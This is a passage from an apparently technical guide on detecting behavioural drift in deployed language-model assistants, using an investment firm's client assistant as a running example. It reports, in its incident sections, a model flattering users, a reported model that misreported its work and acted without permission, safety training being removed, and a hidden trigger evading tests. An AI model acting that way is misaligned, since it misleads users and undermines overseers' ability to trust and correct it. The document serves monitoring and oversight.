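If the true rate has risen to 12%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.0095 per conversation. The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20, and ln 20 is about 3, so this takes roughly 314 conversations, or just over three days. A one-sided test of fixed size would need about 324 conversations for an 80% chance of detection, and the firm could check the result only once.

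This also makes it practical to track several measures. With 20 measures, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold from £20 to £400, but because the wealth grows exponentially, reaching £400 takes only twice as long as reaching £20. The extra measures can be worth the delay. When quality fell slightly on only one topic in Li's experiments, separate tests for each topic often detected the fall, while a test that pooled all topics never did, even with the stronger of two judges scoring 30% of items.

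#### What happens when the change comes late

Keeping the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm below 5% makes later changes slower to detect, because the gambler slowly loses money while nothing changes. After 100 days without a change, or 10,000 conversations, the wealth in the example has typically shrunk by a factor of about e^85. If the handover rate then rises to 12%, the gambler has to win all of that back first, so the alarm takes about 92 days instead of three.

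CUSUM avoids this because it is equivalent to making the same bet but starting again with £1 whenever wealth drops below £1. The firm then has to accept occasional false alarms, because a gambler who can always start again will eventually get lucky. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo generalise the idea in *E-detectors* (2022) by starting a new bet at every observation and combining the bets. An alarm threshold of 1/α then guarantees an average run length (the average number of observations before a false alarm) of at least 1/α. The proof doesn't require independent data or a full model of how the data behave. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), such methods are, as far as its authors know, the first with a proven run length for many problems of this kind.

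Shin and colleagues tested the method on the points difference in every regular-season game the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team played from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no difference would exceed 80 points. Set to run for an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm, the method detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team. A bank could monitor a quality score between 0 and 1 in the same way, without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve.

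Another way to limit the losses is to set each stake from past results, as Li's betting test does. It stakes little while the evidence points to no change. The test raised false alarms in about 3% of unchanged streams. Li compared it with a Page–Hinkley detector, a close relative of CUSUM, after setting the detector's threshold on 60 simulated streams without a change. Li then replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores. The betting test detected the switch in 97% of streams on one dataset and 83% on the other, compared with 8% and 40% for the Page–Hinkley detector.

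That is a large advantage, but the test conditions helped betting. Every change came a quarter of the way through a short stream, after only about 60 scores from the judge, so the gambler had had little time to lose money. If a bank's provider changed the model after a quiet year, the gambler would have had much longer to lose money, and the advantage might be smaller.

### A betting test for language models

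Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, applied betting to the question a firm has after an update: does the current model behave like the approved one? The test needs only the models' answers and works as follows:

1. Send the same prompt to the approved model and the current model.
2. Give each answer a behaviour score between 0 and 1, for example for how toxic it is.
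3. Feed both scores to a small neural network, φ, trained on earlier scores to tell the two models apart.
4. Multiply the wealth by (1 + φ(approved score) − φ(current score)) / e^ε.
5. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 20. Otherwise, retrain the network with the new scores and continue.

The network replaces the fixed multipliers in the handover example. The firm doesn't have to say in advance what kind of change it expects, because the network learns where the scores differ. The network can detect a change in the spread of the scores even if their average stays the same. This matters for safety because two models can have the same average toxicity even if only one occasionally writes something appalling.

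Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average difference, φ(approved score) − φ(current score), that any network of the permitted kind can produce. If the distance is at most the tolerance ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1, so the bet can't be profitable on average. Setting ε to zero gives what they call the exact test, which checks for any change.

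#### Toxicity

The first experiment used three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. Each was trained on unsafe answers to remove its safety training, with ten versions saved along the way. The exact test then compared these versions with the originals, using prompts known to draw out toxic text and an automatic toxicity scorer. Even for the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original, the test detected the change within 2,000 prompts in almost 80% of runs. It needed only hundreds of prompts for versions that had changed more.

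To count false alarms, they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models, but each figure comes from only 24 runs, so "below 5%" means at most one false alarm. A test that raises false alarms 10% of the time would also produce at most one in 24 runs about 29% of the time. When they repeated the check on the ten altered versions of Llama 3, nine had no false alarms and one had two in 24 runs, a rate of 8%. The mathematical proof is better evidence for the 5% limit than these counts.

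For the tolerance test, researchers trained Llama 3 further on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as translation and writing code. All five versions became more toxic, although nobody had intended it. The worst was trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, and it was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. An investment firm that fine-tunes its assistant on harmless fee questions therefore has good reason to retest behaviour unrelated to fees.

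Richter and colleagues set the strictest tolerance at 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. The test still detected all five versions in every run. As they raised the tolerance towards a version's true distance, the detection rate fell, as it should.

The exception was the version trained on translation and two classification tasks. At two tolerance settings where the test should not have raised an alarm, it did so in 3 of 24 runs, or 12.5%. Richter and colleagues put the probability of such a result at no more than 8.6%, but that is the chance of exactly three false alarms at a true rate of 5%. The chance of three or more is about 12%, so bad luck is a plausible explanation. Alternatively, the researchers may have misjudged the true distance, which they could only estimate. For two of the altered models, the estimate was still rising when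 all the available data had been used.

This uncertainty about distance is the main obstacle to using the tolerance test in a bank. The firm can decide that 1,200 handovers a day is too many, but nobody can say from experience whether a distance of 0.0038 is too large. The best available answer is probably to follow Richter and colleagues and set ε to the effect of a change the firm already accepts.

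#### Translation

In the second experiment, Richter and colleagues assumed that a developer would accept any change in translation quality no larger than the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. For Llama 3, the examples raised the average score from 0.168 to 0.177, on a scale where 1 means that a translation matches the reference. They then compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that scored 0.297. The test detected the difference after 100 prompts in nearly all of the 32 runs.

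With larger models, the test raised no alarm in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. Llama 3 70B scored 0.079 without examples and 0.121 with them, and the larger Aya model scored 0.123. The test was right not to raise an alarm, because the difference between the models was about as large as the effect of adding examples, which the developer had agreed to accept. But the new model, Aya, scored over 50% higher than the old one, and the test would not have alerted a firm that had chosen its tolerance carelessly.

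#### Using it at the firm

This method is better than an ordinary test for anyone who checks results repeatedly. Richter and colleagues used a standard test of whether two samples share a distribution, repeating it after every 25 prompts. It raised false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the three models. That is only two false alarms in 24 runs for each of those models, so Li's results are much stronger evidence.

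Random errors in the behaviour score slow the test, but in these experiments they didn't change how many altered models it eventually detected. A scorer that is always too harsh by the same amount does not harm the test. The test can also monitor several behaviours at once, but setting a separate tolerance for each requires separate tests and a Bonferroni correction.

Richter and colleagues say that the test isn't designed for very isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts never set off. The figure of "hundreds of prompts" applies only to changes that affect many answers. Even a test set up with both rates known in advance would need about 1,500 conversations to detect forbidden recommendations rising from 0.5% to 1%.

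The firm also needs answers from the approved model, which the provider may have retired. The firm can therefore collect and score a few thousand answers when it approves the model, then use each one only once.

### Alarms from a few human labels

The prediction-powered method described earlier combines a judge's scores with a small number of human labels. Zhang and colleagues turn it into an alarm by tracking the average error rate since monitoring began. At every step they compute a lower limit for that average, which holds at all times with a chosen probability, and an upper limit for the error rate at approval. The alarm sounds when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than the tolerance.

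In the language-model experiment, a small model answered 16 multiple-choice questions at each step, only one of which had a human label. The questions became harder from step 200, and the true average passed the permitted level at step 280. The method that combined human labels with a judge's labels raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a method that used only the human labels. A better judge led to an earlier alarm. When the method also adjusted how much it relied on the judge, the alarm came at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and at step 509 with the weakest judge tried.

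The saving is modest. Zhang and colleagues usually accepted up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a bank. A stricter limit would delay all of these alarms.

Averaging the error rate since the start creates a further delay that more labelling can't remove. Suppose the assistant gets 5% of fee answers wrong for 200 days, the firm tolerates a rise of two percentage points, and an update then raises the error rate to 10%. The average since day one doesn't pass 7% for another 133 days. The method suits a slow, lasting decline soon after approval. To detect a sudden change after a long stable period, the firm should restart the average regularly and divide its permitted chance of a false alarm among the restarts.

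### Which guarantees survive real traffic

The formulas for sample size and the PSI assume that conversations are independent. Xie argues that this is rarely true of a deployed language model, because users react to earlier answers, documents change, and tools feed results back into later requests. Xie therefore looks for a change in how each score depends on what came before.

Random sampling removes some of the dependence, because if the firm scores 100 of 10,000 conversations, few of them will come from the same client. Sampling can't remove the effect of events that affect everybody on the same day. Suppose market news moves the true handover rate up or down by about three percentage points from one day to the next. Over ten days, this adds roughly one point of uncertainty to the average, as much as chance adds in a sample of 1,000 conversations. Scoring more conversations each day wouldn't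 reduce this uncertainty, so the firm would have to collect data over more days.

Betting tests work without independence, as long as every bet is fair given everything that has happened so far. For the handover bet, this means the chance of a handover must never exceed 8%. The fall in the markets described earlier raised the rate to 14% without any change in the assistant. At 14%, the gambler reaches £20 after about 160 conversations, so less than two days of worried clients would set off the alarm. The firm may want to know that the traffic has changed, but the chance of wrongly blaming the assistant is no longer limited to 5%.

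A better approach is to use a separate baseline for each kind of question. The comparison then stays fair when the mix of questions changes, but not when clients start asking harder questions of the same kind.

The test by Richter and colleagues is less exposed to changes in the prompts, because both models answer the same ones. If the models are identical, no change in the prompts can make the exact test's bets profitable on average. The firm loses that protection if it compares stored answers to old questions with new answers to new ones. With a tolerance above zero, a change in the prompts can also increase the measured distance between two models that haven't changed. The method by Zhang and colleagues allows traffic to shift in any way, but it requires people to label a random sample of current traffic. Its alarm means that clients are getting more wrong answers, whatever the cause.

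All these guarantees also fail if someone adjusts the settings after seeing the results. In simulations for *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a monitor raised false alarms at three times its permitted rate when its error allowance was chosen after the outcome. Six schedules that fixed the allowance before each query stayed within the limit. The firm should write down its thresholds, tolerances and sampling plan before monitoring starts, and treat any later change as the start of a new test.

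*Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) argues that groups of AI agents drift naturally as they interact, which makes fixed baselines useless, and proposes charts that adapt to the drift. Such a chart can detect a sudden change, but its baseline will gradually shift to include behaviour that nobody approved. A bank that runs a group of agents would need an adaptive chart for sudden changes and a separate comparison with the behaviour originally approved.

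After a real alarm, the old guarantees no longer apply. Xie recommends suspending them and rebuilding them on data from the new conditions.

### Matching the method to the use

| Method | Best use at the firm | What it controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI with cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.25 | A familiar summary in reports, not an alarm | Nothing exact | Misses harmful changes in small categories |
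| Replacement for the PSI, Potgieter and colleagues | A planned check of common outcomes, such as each quarter | Chance of a false alarm in one check | Assumes independent conversations |
| Test of fixed size, NIST | One planned comparison with the baseline | Chance of a false alarm and chance of detection | Allows only one look |
| CUSUM | Daily monitoring of a rate with a well-measured baseline | Average time between false alarms | Sensitive to errors in the baseline |
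| Single bet | A limited watch, such as the month after an update | Chance of ever raising a false alarm | Slow if the change comes late |
| Restarted bets, Shin and colleagues | Monitoring with no end date when scores are dependent | Average time between false alarms | Cautious thresholds lengthen the delay |
| Betting test, Richter and colleagues | Comparing an old and a new version on the same prompts | Chance of ever raising a false alarm | Hard to choose the tolerance |
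| Prediction-powered monitoring, Zhang and colleagues | Tracking the error rate clients experience when human labels are scarce | Chance of ever raising a false alarm | Long quiet periods hide sudden changes |

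## Finding the cause of an alarm and acting on it

An alarm means results no longer match the baseline. The cause could be the judge, the provider's model, the clients' questions or the firm's own setup, and each needs a different response.

Suppose the investment firm now has its model judge score all 10,000 conversations every night. On Tuesday 17 November 2026, the compliance team finds that the judge flagged 323 of Monday's conversations for forbidden recommendations, compared with 244 on a normal day. The daily count typically varies by only about 15 by chance, so something has changed. The provider has announced nothing. Markets fell on Monday, and the log record shown earlier, in which the assistant told a client to sell a bond fund, is from that afternoon.

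### Five checks, in order

The staff check the measuring instrument first and work outwards. They search the firm's own change records last because a busy firm changes something almost every day, so a search will nearly always find a plausible cause. By then, the earlier checks have shown them what kind of change to look for.

**The judge.** The staff rerun the judge on its fixed set of 2,000 acceptable conversations, of which it normally flags about 40. If forbidden recommendations had not risen, the judge would now have to flag about 56 of these to produce Monday's count, but it flags 41. The fixed set contains only old answers, so the staff also read 50 of Monday's flagged conversations. At the approved rate, about nine would contain a real breach, but the staff find 20.

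The hourly test sends fixed prompts straight to the provider, and its results have not changed. The 20 risky questions, also fixed, go through the whole assistant and now draw a forbidden recommendation in 20% of runs, up from 10%. A change in clients' questions therefore can't be the only cause. The provider's model is probably not the cause either, though the hourly test could miss a new safety filter.

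The staff replay 1,000 investment questions from October's log through the present system. The judge flagged 60 of the original answers and flags 99 of the new ones, which corresponds to a rise in the true rate from about 4.5% to 9%. The staff run the replay twice, once with the documents and tool results stored in the log and once with the current ones. The rate rises both times, so neither a new document nor a faulty tool is responsible.

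During replays, the software has to return stored tool results instead of calling the real tools, or it may send advisers hundreds of transfers with no client present. Each replay should regenerate only one answer, with the earlier messages fixed, because what the client wrote next depended on the original answer.

**The mix of requests.** On Monday, 1,500 conversations concerned buying, selling or holding investments, instead of the usual 1,000. At the approved rates for each kind of conversation, the firm should have expected

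1,500 × 4.5% + 8,500 × 0.056% ≈ 72 forbidden recommendations.

The corrected flag rate gives about 140 cases, compared with 50 on a normal day. Worried clients therefore account for about 22 of the 90 extra cases, and a change in how the assistant answers accounts for the other 68.

On Monday morning, somebody at the firm replaced version 13 of the assistant's instructions with version 14, which has new opening hours, a shorter greeting and the line "be as helpful as possible". The staff run the risky questions again with version 13, then with version 14 without that line. The rate returns to about 10% both times, so the line is the cause. The first run also rules out a change by the provider, because today's model with the approved instructions still behaves as approved on these questions.

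| Check | Result | What it ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Same flags on old answers; more real breaches among new flags | A stricter judge |
| Fixed prompts | Provider's model unchanged; assistant worse | Clients' questions as the only cause |
| Old requests | Worse with both old and current documents | A document or tool |
| Mix of requests | More investment questions, but too few to explain the rise | The market fall as the main cause |
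| Firm's changes | Normal once one line was gone | The provider, and the other edits |

All this involves scoring about 7,000 answers, which costs less than $300 at the earlier price of four cents each. The firm's schedule called for running the task test set after any change to the assistant, but nobody did because the edit looked trivial.

If the second check had pointed to the provider, the staff would have sent the provider the identifiers of the worst responses and run the same prompts through another company that hosts the model. A difference between the two hosts' responses would have suggested a fault in the serving software.

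### When there is no single cause

Some investigations have less clear results. In autumn 2025, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, complained that it was getting worse, although the company's main product measures showed no decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a team spent a week proposing possible explanations and testing them one by one. Engineers had already removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off) to reduce the number of possible causes.

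The team found several small problems but no large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. A bug that could make the model change language mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Answers got worse each time the software summarised a long conversation to save space, and more sessions were using those summaries. Users had also connected more tools. The team ruled out the web search feature, two months of instruction changes and two stray newline characters as causes.

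A bank could easily face the same combination of small faults and changing use. It should set a deadline for diagnosis in advance. When the deadline arrives, it should choose its response based on the measured harm, even if it has not found the cause.

### What companies have reported about their own failures

The table below draws on OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. For Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, it uses a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

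| System | What changed | How long it lasted | How the company reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2025 | New training made the model too eager to please | 24 to 29 April | New instructions, then the previous version |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 | Some requests went to servers meant for very long inputs | 5 August to 4 September; mid-September or later on some platforms | Corrected routing |
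| Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, 2025 | A server setting produced stray characters | 25 August to 2 September | Rollback |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably others, 2025 | A compiler fault sometimes discarded the likeliest token | Late August to 4 September; 12 September for Opus 3 | Rollback |
| Grok, 2025 | An update brought back old instructions | 16 hours from 7 July | Bot switched off, old code removed |
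| Claude Code, 2026 | Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Old default restored |
| Claude Code, 2026 | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Bug fixed |
| Claude Code, 2026 | An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Instruction removed |

#### GPT-4o

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the GPT-4o update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. The company released the update anyway, and the model began to validate people's doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive acts.

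OpenAI now thinks the problem came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The release test also depended partly on those ratings, so it was ill-suited to catching the fault. An investment firm would have the same problem if it judged its assistant by client satisfaction, since a client may be pleased to be told to sell.

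#### The Claude faults of 2025

Anthropic's routing fault was hard to see because it affected few requests. On 5 August, it affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A routine change to how the company balanced traffic between servers made it worse on 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the fault affected some users much more than average.

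Regularly sending a fixed prompt would probably have missed the fault in its early weeks. If a firm sends ten requests an hour and 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server, each hour's batch has only about an 8% chance of reaching it. If 16% of requests go there, the chance rises to 82%, but one or two odd answers out of ten might still not trigger an alarm.

Anthropic says that its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users' complaints led the company to investigate, but the three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints pointed to no single cause. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) shows that the company opened a public incident only in early September, about a month after the first fault began.

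The faults affected some hosting platforms much more than others. The routing fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and affected less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The stray characters appeared only on Anthropic's own platform. A bank using Bedrock would have overreacted if it had suspended its assistant after reading about the 16%, which is a good reason for operators to measure their own traffic.

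Stray characters are also easy to catch, because a fixed rule can search every English answer for Thai or Chinese script with very little computation. If a fault put such characters in 0.25% of the client assistant's conversations, the rule would find 25 a day, while the 100 conversations that people review each day would include one every four days on average.

#### Grok's instructions

Chauvin and colleagues count three Grok incidents in 2025, all of which involved the bot's instructions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that in February an employee of xAI, the company behind Grok, made the bot ignore sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. On 14 May, an unauthorised edit made it raise South African racial politics in unrelated conversations. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI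 admitted that whoever made the edit had got round its review process. The company promised checks to stop employees changing instructions without review, and a team to watch the bot's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, a software update added obsolete instructions to Grok's current ones, and the bot began posting extremist content. Engineers found the harmful lines by removing instructions and retesting. Willison (2025) reproduces the three they identified, which told Grok not to fear offending people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. Together, the three led Grok to echo whatever a thread already contained, including hate speech, though the last two look harmless by themselves.

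A check that hashes the complete instructions sent with each request and compares the hash with the approved one would have found both faults at the first request. It would also have caught the investment firm's version 14. No test of the underlying model would have found either of the first two faults.

#### Claude Code in 2026

The changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, did not affect the interface through which other firms use its models. Anthropic had spent several weeks testing the instruction to write less and had seen no decline. After users complained, it ran a broader set of evaluations while removing instructions line by line, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. The bug that deleted the model's reasoning had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. An unrelated change in how the product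 displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the public version.

Users' reports were decisive in both Anthropic investigations, so the investment firm should give clients and advisers a simple way to report an odd answer. Each report should include the conversation's identifier. OpenAI's Codex team found that linking each complaint to the hardware that produced the answer was one of its most useful changes.

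Providers' status pages are worth watching but may give little detail at first. In the initial notice in *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), from 27 October, OpenAI listed three affected parts of the interface and said only that it was investigating a potential issue.

### A change of format can look like a decline

The best-known early evidence of drift is a 2023 study of ChatGPT by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. Chishti and colleagues cite its finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% in March to 10% in June.

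Critics replied that part of the apparent decline came from a change of format. The newer version often put formatting marks around its code, so the code failed to run when the testers pasted in the whole answer, even if the code itself was correct. The study showed that the model's behaviour had changed, but the fall from 52% to 10% did not measure lost ability.

When a score falls suddenly, somebody should read 20 of the failed answers before calling the provider. If the assistant has started writing "£1,200.00" where it used to write "£1200", a rule that compares text may mark every correct fee as wrong. Whether the new format matters depends on how the answer is used. A client won't notice, but a payment program that expects the old format might reject every instruction.

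### Choosing a response

The firm can act before it finishes its diagnosis. On Tuesday morning, the staff can see from the log that the instructions changed the day before. Restoring version 13 takes minutes and does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so they do it at 10 a.m. and continue the investigation on a test copy. If they had waited until Wednesday evening for proof, the assistant would have made about 120 more forbidden recommendations.

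The firm still needs the controlled tests after a rollback. If flags fell on Wednesday because markets had recovered, it might blame the wrong edit and repeat the mistake later. While the extra investment questions continue, the firm should expect about 263 flags a day, not 244, from an assistant that is working as approved.

*RADE* offers a sensible rule for severity. It weighs failures such as a mistaken refund against the system's benefits, but treats severe harms as limits that no benefit can offset. For the assistant, a slightly longer queue for advisers can be weighed against the benefits, but a client selling a pension investment because of a forbidden recommendation should be treated as a severe harm.

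| Response | When the firm would use it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| More review | The provider's model has changed, but task scores are within tolerance | Doubles the human sample for two weeks |
| Restricted use | Wrong answers have passed the tolerance on one subject | Sends that subject to staff, or lets the assistant only draft replies |
| Earlier version | A recent edit or update has caused a harmful change | Restores the last approved version |
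| Fallback | The change is harmful and no approved version is available | Moves clients to a second model or to staff |
| Suspension | The assistant has passed a limit for severe harm and no safe fallback has enough capacity | Switches the assistant off |

A firm can easily return to an earlier version if it made the change itself. If the provider made the change, the firm can go back only while the provider still offers the old version. Even OpenAI needed about 24 hours to return ChatGPT to the previous GPT-4o, and it used revised instructions to reduce the harm in the meantime. A firm can also use revised instructions until it can go back, provided it tests them too.

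#### Will the fallback work?

Breeden argues in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* that a firm should set in advance the limits at which it will disconnect a model, and that the fallback must be able to take over quickly in an emergency. People who would replace the model need to be trained and on call, and the firm should already be running and monitoring any replacement model alongside the first.

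The investment firm's advisers could not have handled all of Monday's investment questions. At the approved rates, Monday's conversations would have led to about 950 handovers. If the assistant had handed over every investment question, the total would have been about 1,925, but the advisers can deal with only 1,200. The firm would have had to offer callbacks the next day or let some clients wait. More clients want advice when the market falls, so the firm should plan a fallback with enough capacity for those days.

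A rival provider's model may also be unavailable when it is needed as a fallback. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all suffered outages within about three hours, according to The AI Downside's blog post *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026). The companies gave no clear cause. The post attributes the outages to shared cloud services, but says that users moving from one failed service to the next could partly explain them. Claude's Sonnet models kept working while Opus returned errors, so a smaller model from the same provider might have been the better fallback that day. An open-weight model on the firm's own machines would not depend on outside services, but it would need its own approval.

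#### Finding the clients who were affected

After restoring version 13, the staff still need to contact the clients who had already received bad advice. While version 14 was live, on Monday and for two hours on Tuesday, the assistant probably made about 175 forbidden recommendations. The judge probably flagged about 157 of them among some 400 flags in total, and staff can read them all. To look for the rest, they can search the unflagged investment conversations for similar wording and check which clients placed an order soon afterwards. They should first call the clients who placed orders.

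### Who decides, and who checks the decision

Stopping the assistant should be easier than restarting it. The manager responsible for it, or the compliance officer on duty, should be able to restrict or suspend it at any hour without anyone else's approval, within limits the firm wrote down in advance. A needless suspension means a day of extra calls for the firm, but waiting for a committee while the assistant gives clients forbidden advice could do much more harm.

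Restarting the assistant should require approval from someone who did not build it and whose pay does not depend on its use, normally a member of the validation team. That person should see the raw results, choose some test questions independently, and have the power to refuse. They should also check decisions to take no action. A product manager who closes every alarm as "market conditions" may sometimes be right, but the firm won't know unless someone else repeats the calculation.

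OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update shows why the power to refuse an update matters. Expert testers who had doubts could voice them, but the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers. It has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the problems are hard to measure and the user tests look good. A bank's validator who says "this feels wrong" should be able to delay an update long enough to design a test.

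Written rules also need software to enforce them. xAI had a review process in May 2025, but someone bypassed it. The investment firm's software should load only versions of the instructions that a second person has approved.

### Adopting a planned update

When a provider releases a new model, the firm has time to find problems before clients do. Chishti and colleagues propose three controls:

- A **production contract** states the required behaviour with measurable thresholds.
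- A **test suite** groups questions by the kind of harm that a failure would cause.
- A **compatibility gate** blocks the new version if any group misses its threshold.

Their example is a coding assistant that must pass more than 95% of its database tests, follow the required format every time and produce no security violations. For the client assistant, separate groups could cover fee answers, handovers, account lookups and forbidden recommendations.

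In the small manual trial mentioned earlier, Chishti and colleagues used only 25 prompts and chose their thresholds by intuition. They still found failures that a single overall score could have hidden. Password and database tasks stayed stable between versions, but tasks requiring a strict data format often broke. They also saw a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail one the next, and they suggest the provider may have silently changed the model. With so few runs, ordinary variation could explain the failure equally well.

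#### How many requests get a different outcome

The average score can improve while some clients get worse answers. Suppose the old version answers 900 of 1,000 fee questions correctly and the new one answers 930. The new version might have corrected 80 wrong answers but got 50 wrong that the old version got right. Researchers call those 50 negative flips. If most of them concern pension charges, the firm may reasonably reject the new version even though it scores three percentage points higher overall.

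The firm can measure change with D, the share of requests whose outcome differs between versions, but it first needs to know how large D is when nothing has changed. In the task test set described earlier, the assistant always hands over 80 questions and hands over the other 20 half the time. Two runs of the same version will disagree on half of those 20 on average, so D is 10% even without a change. If a new version differs only in always answering five of the 80 questions itself, D rises to 15%, and the extra five points are the real change. The firm should compare two runs of the old version, two runs of the new version, and a run of the old with a run of the new. It should then read each request whose outcome changed between versions, because five unwanted answers to "Should I sell?" matter more than 50 unnecessary handovers.

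OpenAI faced this kind of choice in September 2026 and decided not to release its new model. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, says the model was less lazy than its predecessor but worse at telling users truthfully what it had done, and that it sometimes pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* confirms the decision. A bank that relied on one overall score might well have adopted such a model, even though it most needs an agent with access to accounts to be honest and ask permission.

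#### Staged release

Tests before adoption use questions the firm thought of, so the next step is to try the new version on real ones. In a shadow run, the new version answers live questions, but clients see only the old version's answers. This exposes nobody to harm, but it can't show how clients would react to the new answers.

The firm can then give the new version to a random 1% of clients, who have about 100 conversations a day, and have people score all of those conversations. Suppose the update triples forbidden recommendations from 0.5% to 1.5%. By the earlier calculation, the firm needs about 580 conversations, or six days, for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Clients receive about six extra forbidden recommendations in that time. If the firm had moved all clients at once and still scored 100 conversations a day, detection would have taken just as long and clients would have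 received about 600 extra.

Random assignment also keeps market news from skewing the comparison, because the news affects the questions sent to both versions on the same days. The firm should keep each client on one version, or a client who asks a follow-up question may get contradictory answers.

A staged release reveals only the problems that the developer measures. OpenAI's small user trial of GPT-4o measured whether people liked the model, and they did. In 2025, Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first, but it still missed its three faults. After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic promised broader evaluations as well as gradual releases and longer waiting periods for any change that might make the model less capable.

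### Keep the original approval as a second reference

After adopting an update, a firm will want to measure a new baseline so that differences it has already accepted don't keep setting off alarms. But if each new baseline replaces the last, small changes can add up unnoticed, as in the earlier example of monthly moves.

Suppose five updates in two years each raise the rate of forbidden recommendations by 0.1 percentage points. The firm would need more than 41,000 scored conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting the first rise, from 0.5% to 0.6%, so it will probably miss each step. After the fifth update, the rate is 1%, and 100 clients a day receive a forbidden recommendation instead of 50. Comparing the latest version with the version originally approved requires only about 1,970 conversations, because the total change is five times as large as each step.

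OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case of this kind of growth. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers, which did not seem especially alarming. Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4. Engineers then split the traffic by users' chosen personality and found that the "Nerdy" setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". A training reward for that personality had given higher scores to metaphors about creatures, and the habit had spread to answers that did not use the setting. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anybody found the cause, so it had the habit too. OpenAI does not discuss baselines, but a monitor that reset its baseline with each version would have registered several modest rises instead of one large one. At a bank, the growing habit could be a slightly more confident tone about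 investments.

The firm should therefore keep two references. It compares daily results with the working baseline, which the validators may replace after an approved update. At least once a quarter, and before accepting any new working baseline, it also compares results with those from the original approval. If the total difference exceeds the original tolerance, the firm revalidates the assistant, even if each individual change passed.

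The second comparison works only if the firm can score both sets of answers in the same way. It has to keep the original questions and answers, and rescore those answers whenever it changes the judge. If the firm deliberately changes its requirements, for example by deciding that the assistant should hand over more questions, the validators can approve a new reference for handovers and keep the other references unchanged.

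A market fall does not justify replacing either reference, so the 140 forbidden recommendations a day in the week after 16 November should not be treated as the new normal for nervous clients. Separate baselines for investment and routine questions already account for the 22 extra cases that the clients' questions explain, and would still raise an alarm about the other 68.

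## What outputs cannot show

Monitoring can detect a departure only if it affects something the firm scores. Some failures are too rare to appear in a sample, and others occur only in conditions the firm never tests. An answer can also be faulty because of what it omits. More data would close some of these gaps, but others require a different kind of evidence, which a bank using a vendor's model may not be able to get.

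### Rare behaviour

Suppose that once in every 10,000 conversations, or about once a day, the investment firm's assistant tells one client about another client's holdings. Staff score 100 conversations a day, or 3,000 in a 30-day month. The chance that at least one of the 3,000 contains a leak is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 26%.

The staff will see no leaks in about three months out of four, although about 30 will have happened in each month. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they would need to score about 30,000 conversations, which would take 300 days.

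If staff find no cases in *n* conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After a month with no cases, that limit is 0.1%, or ten leaks a day. The limit is much higher for small groups of clients. If 1% of conversations are with recently bereaved people, the month's sample contains only about 30 of them, and even if staff find no failures in those 30, the failure rate for that group could be almost 10%.

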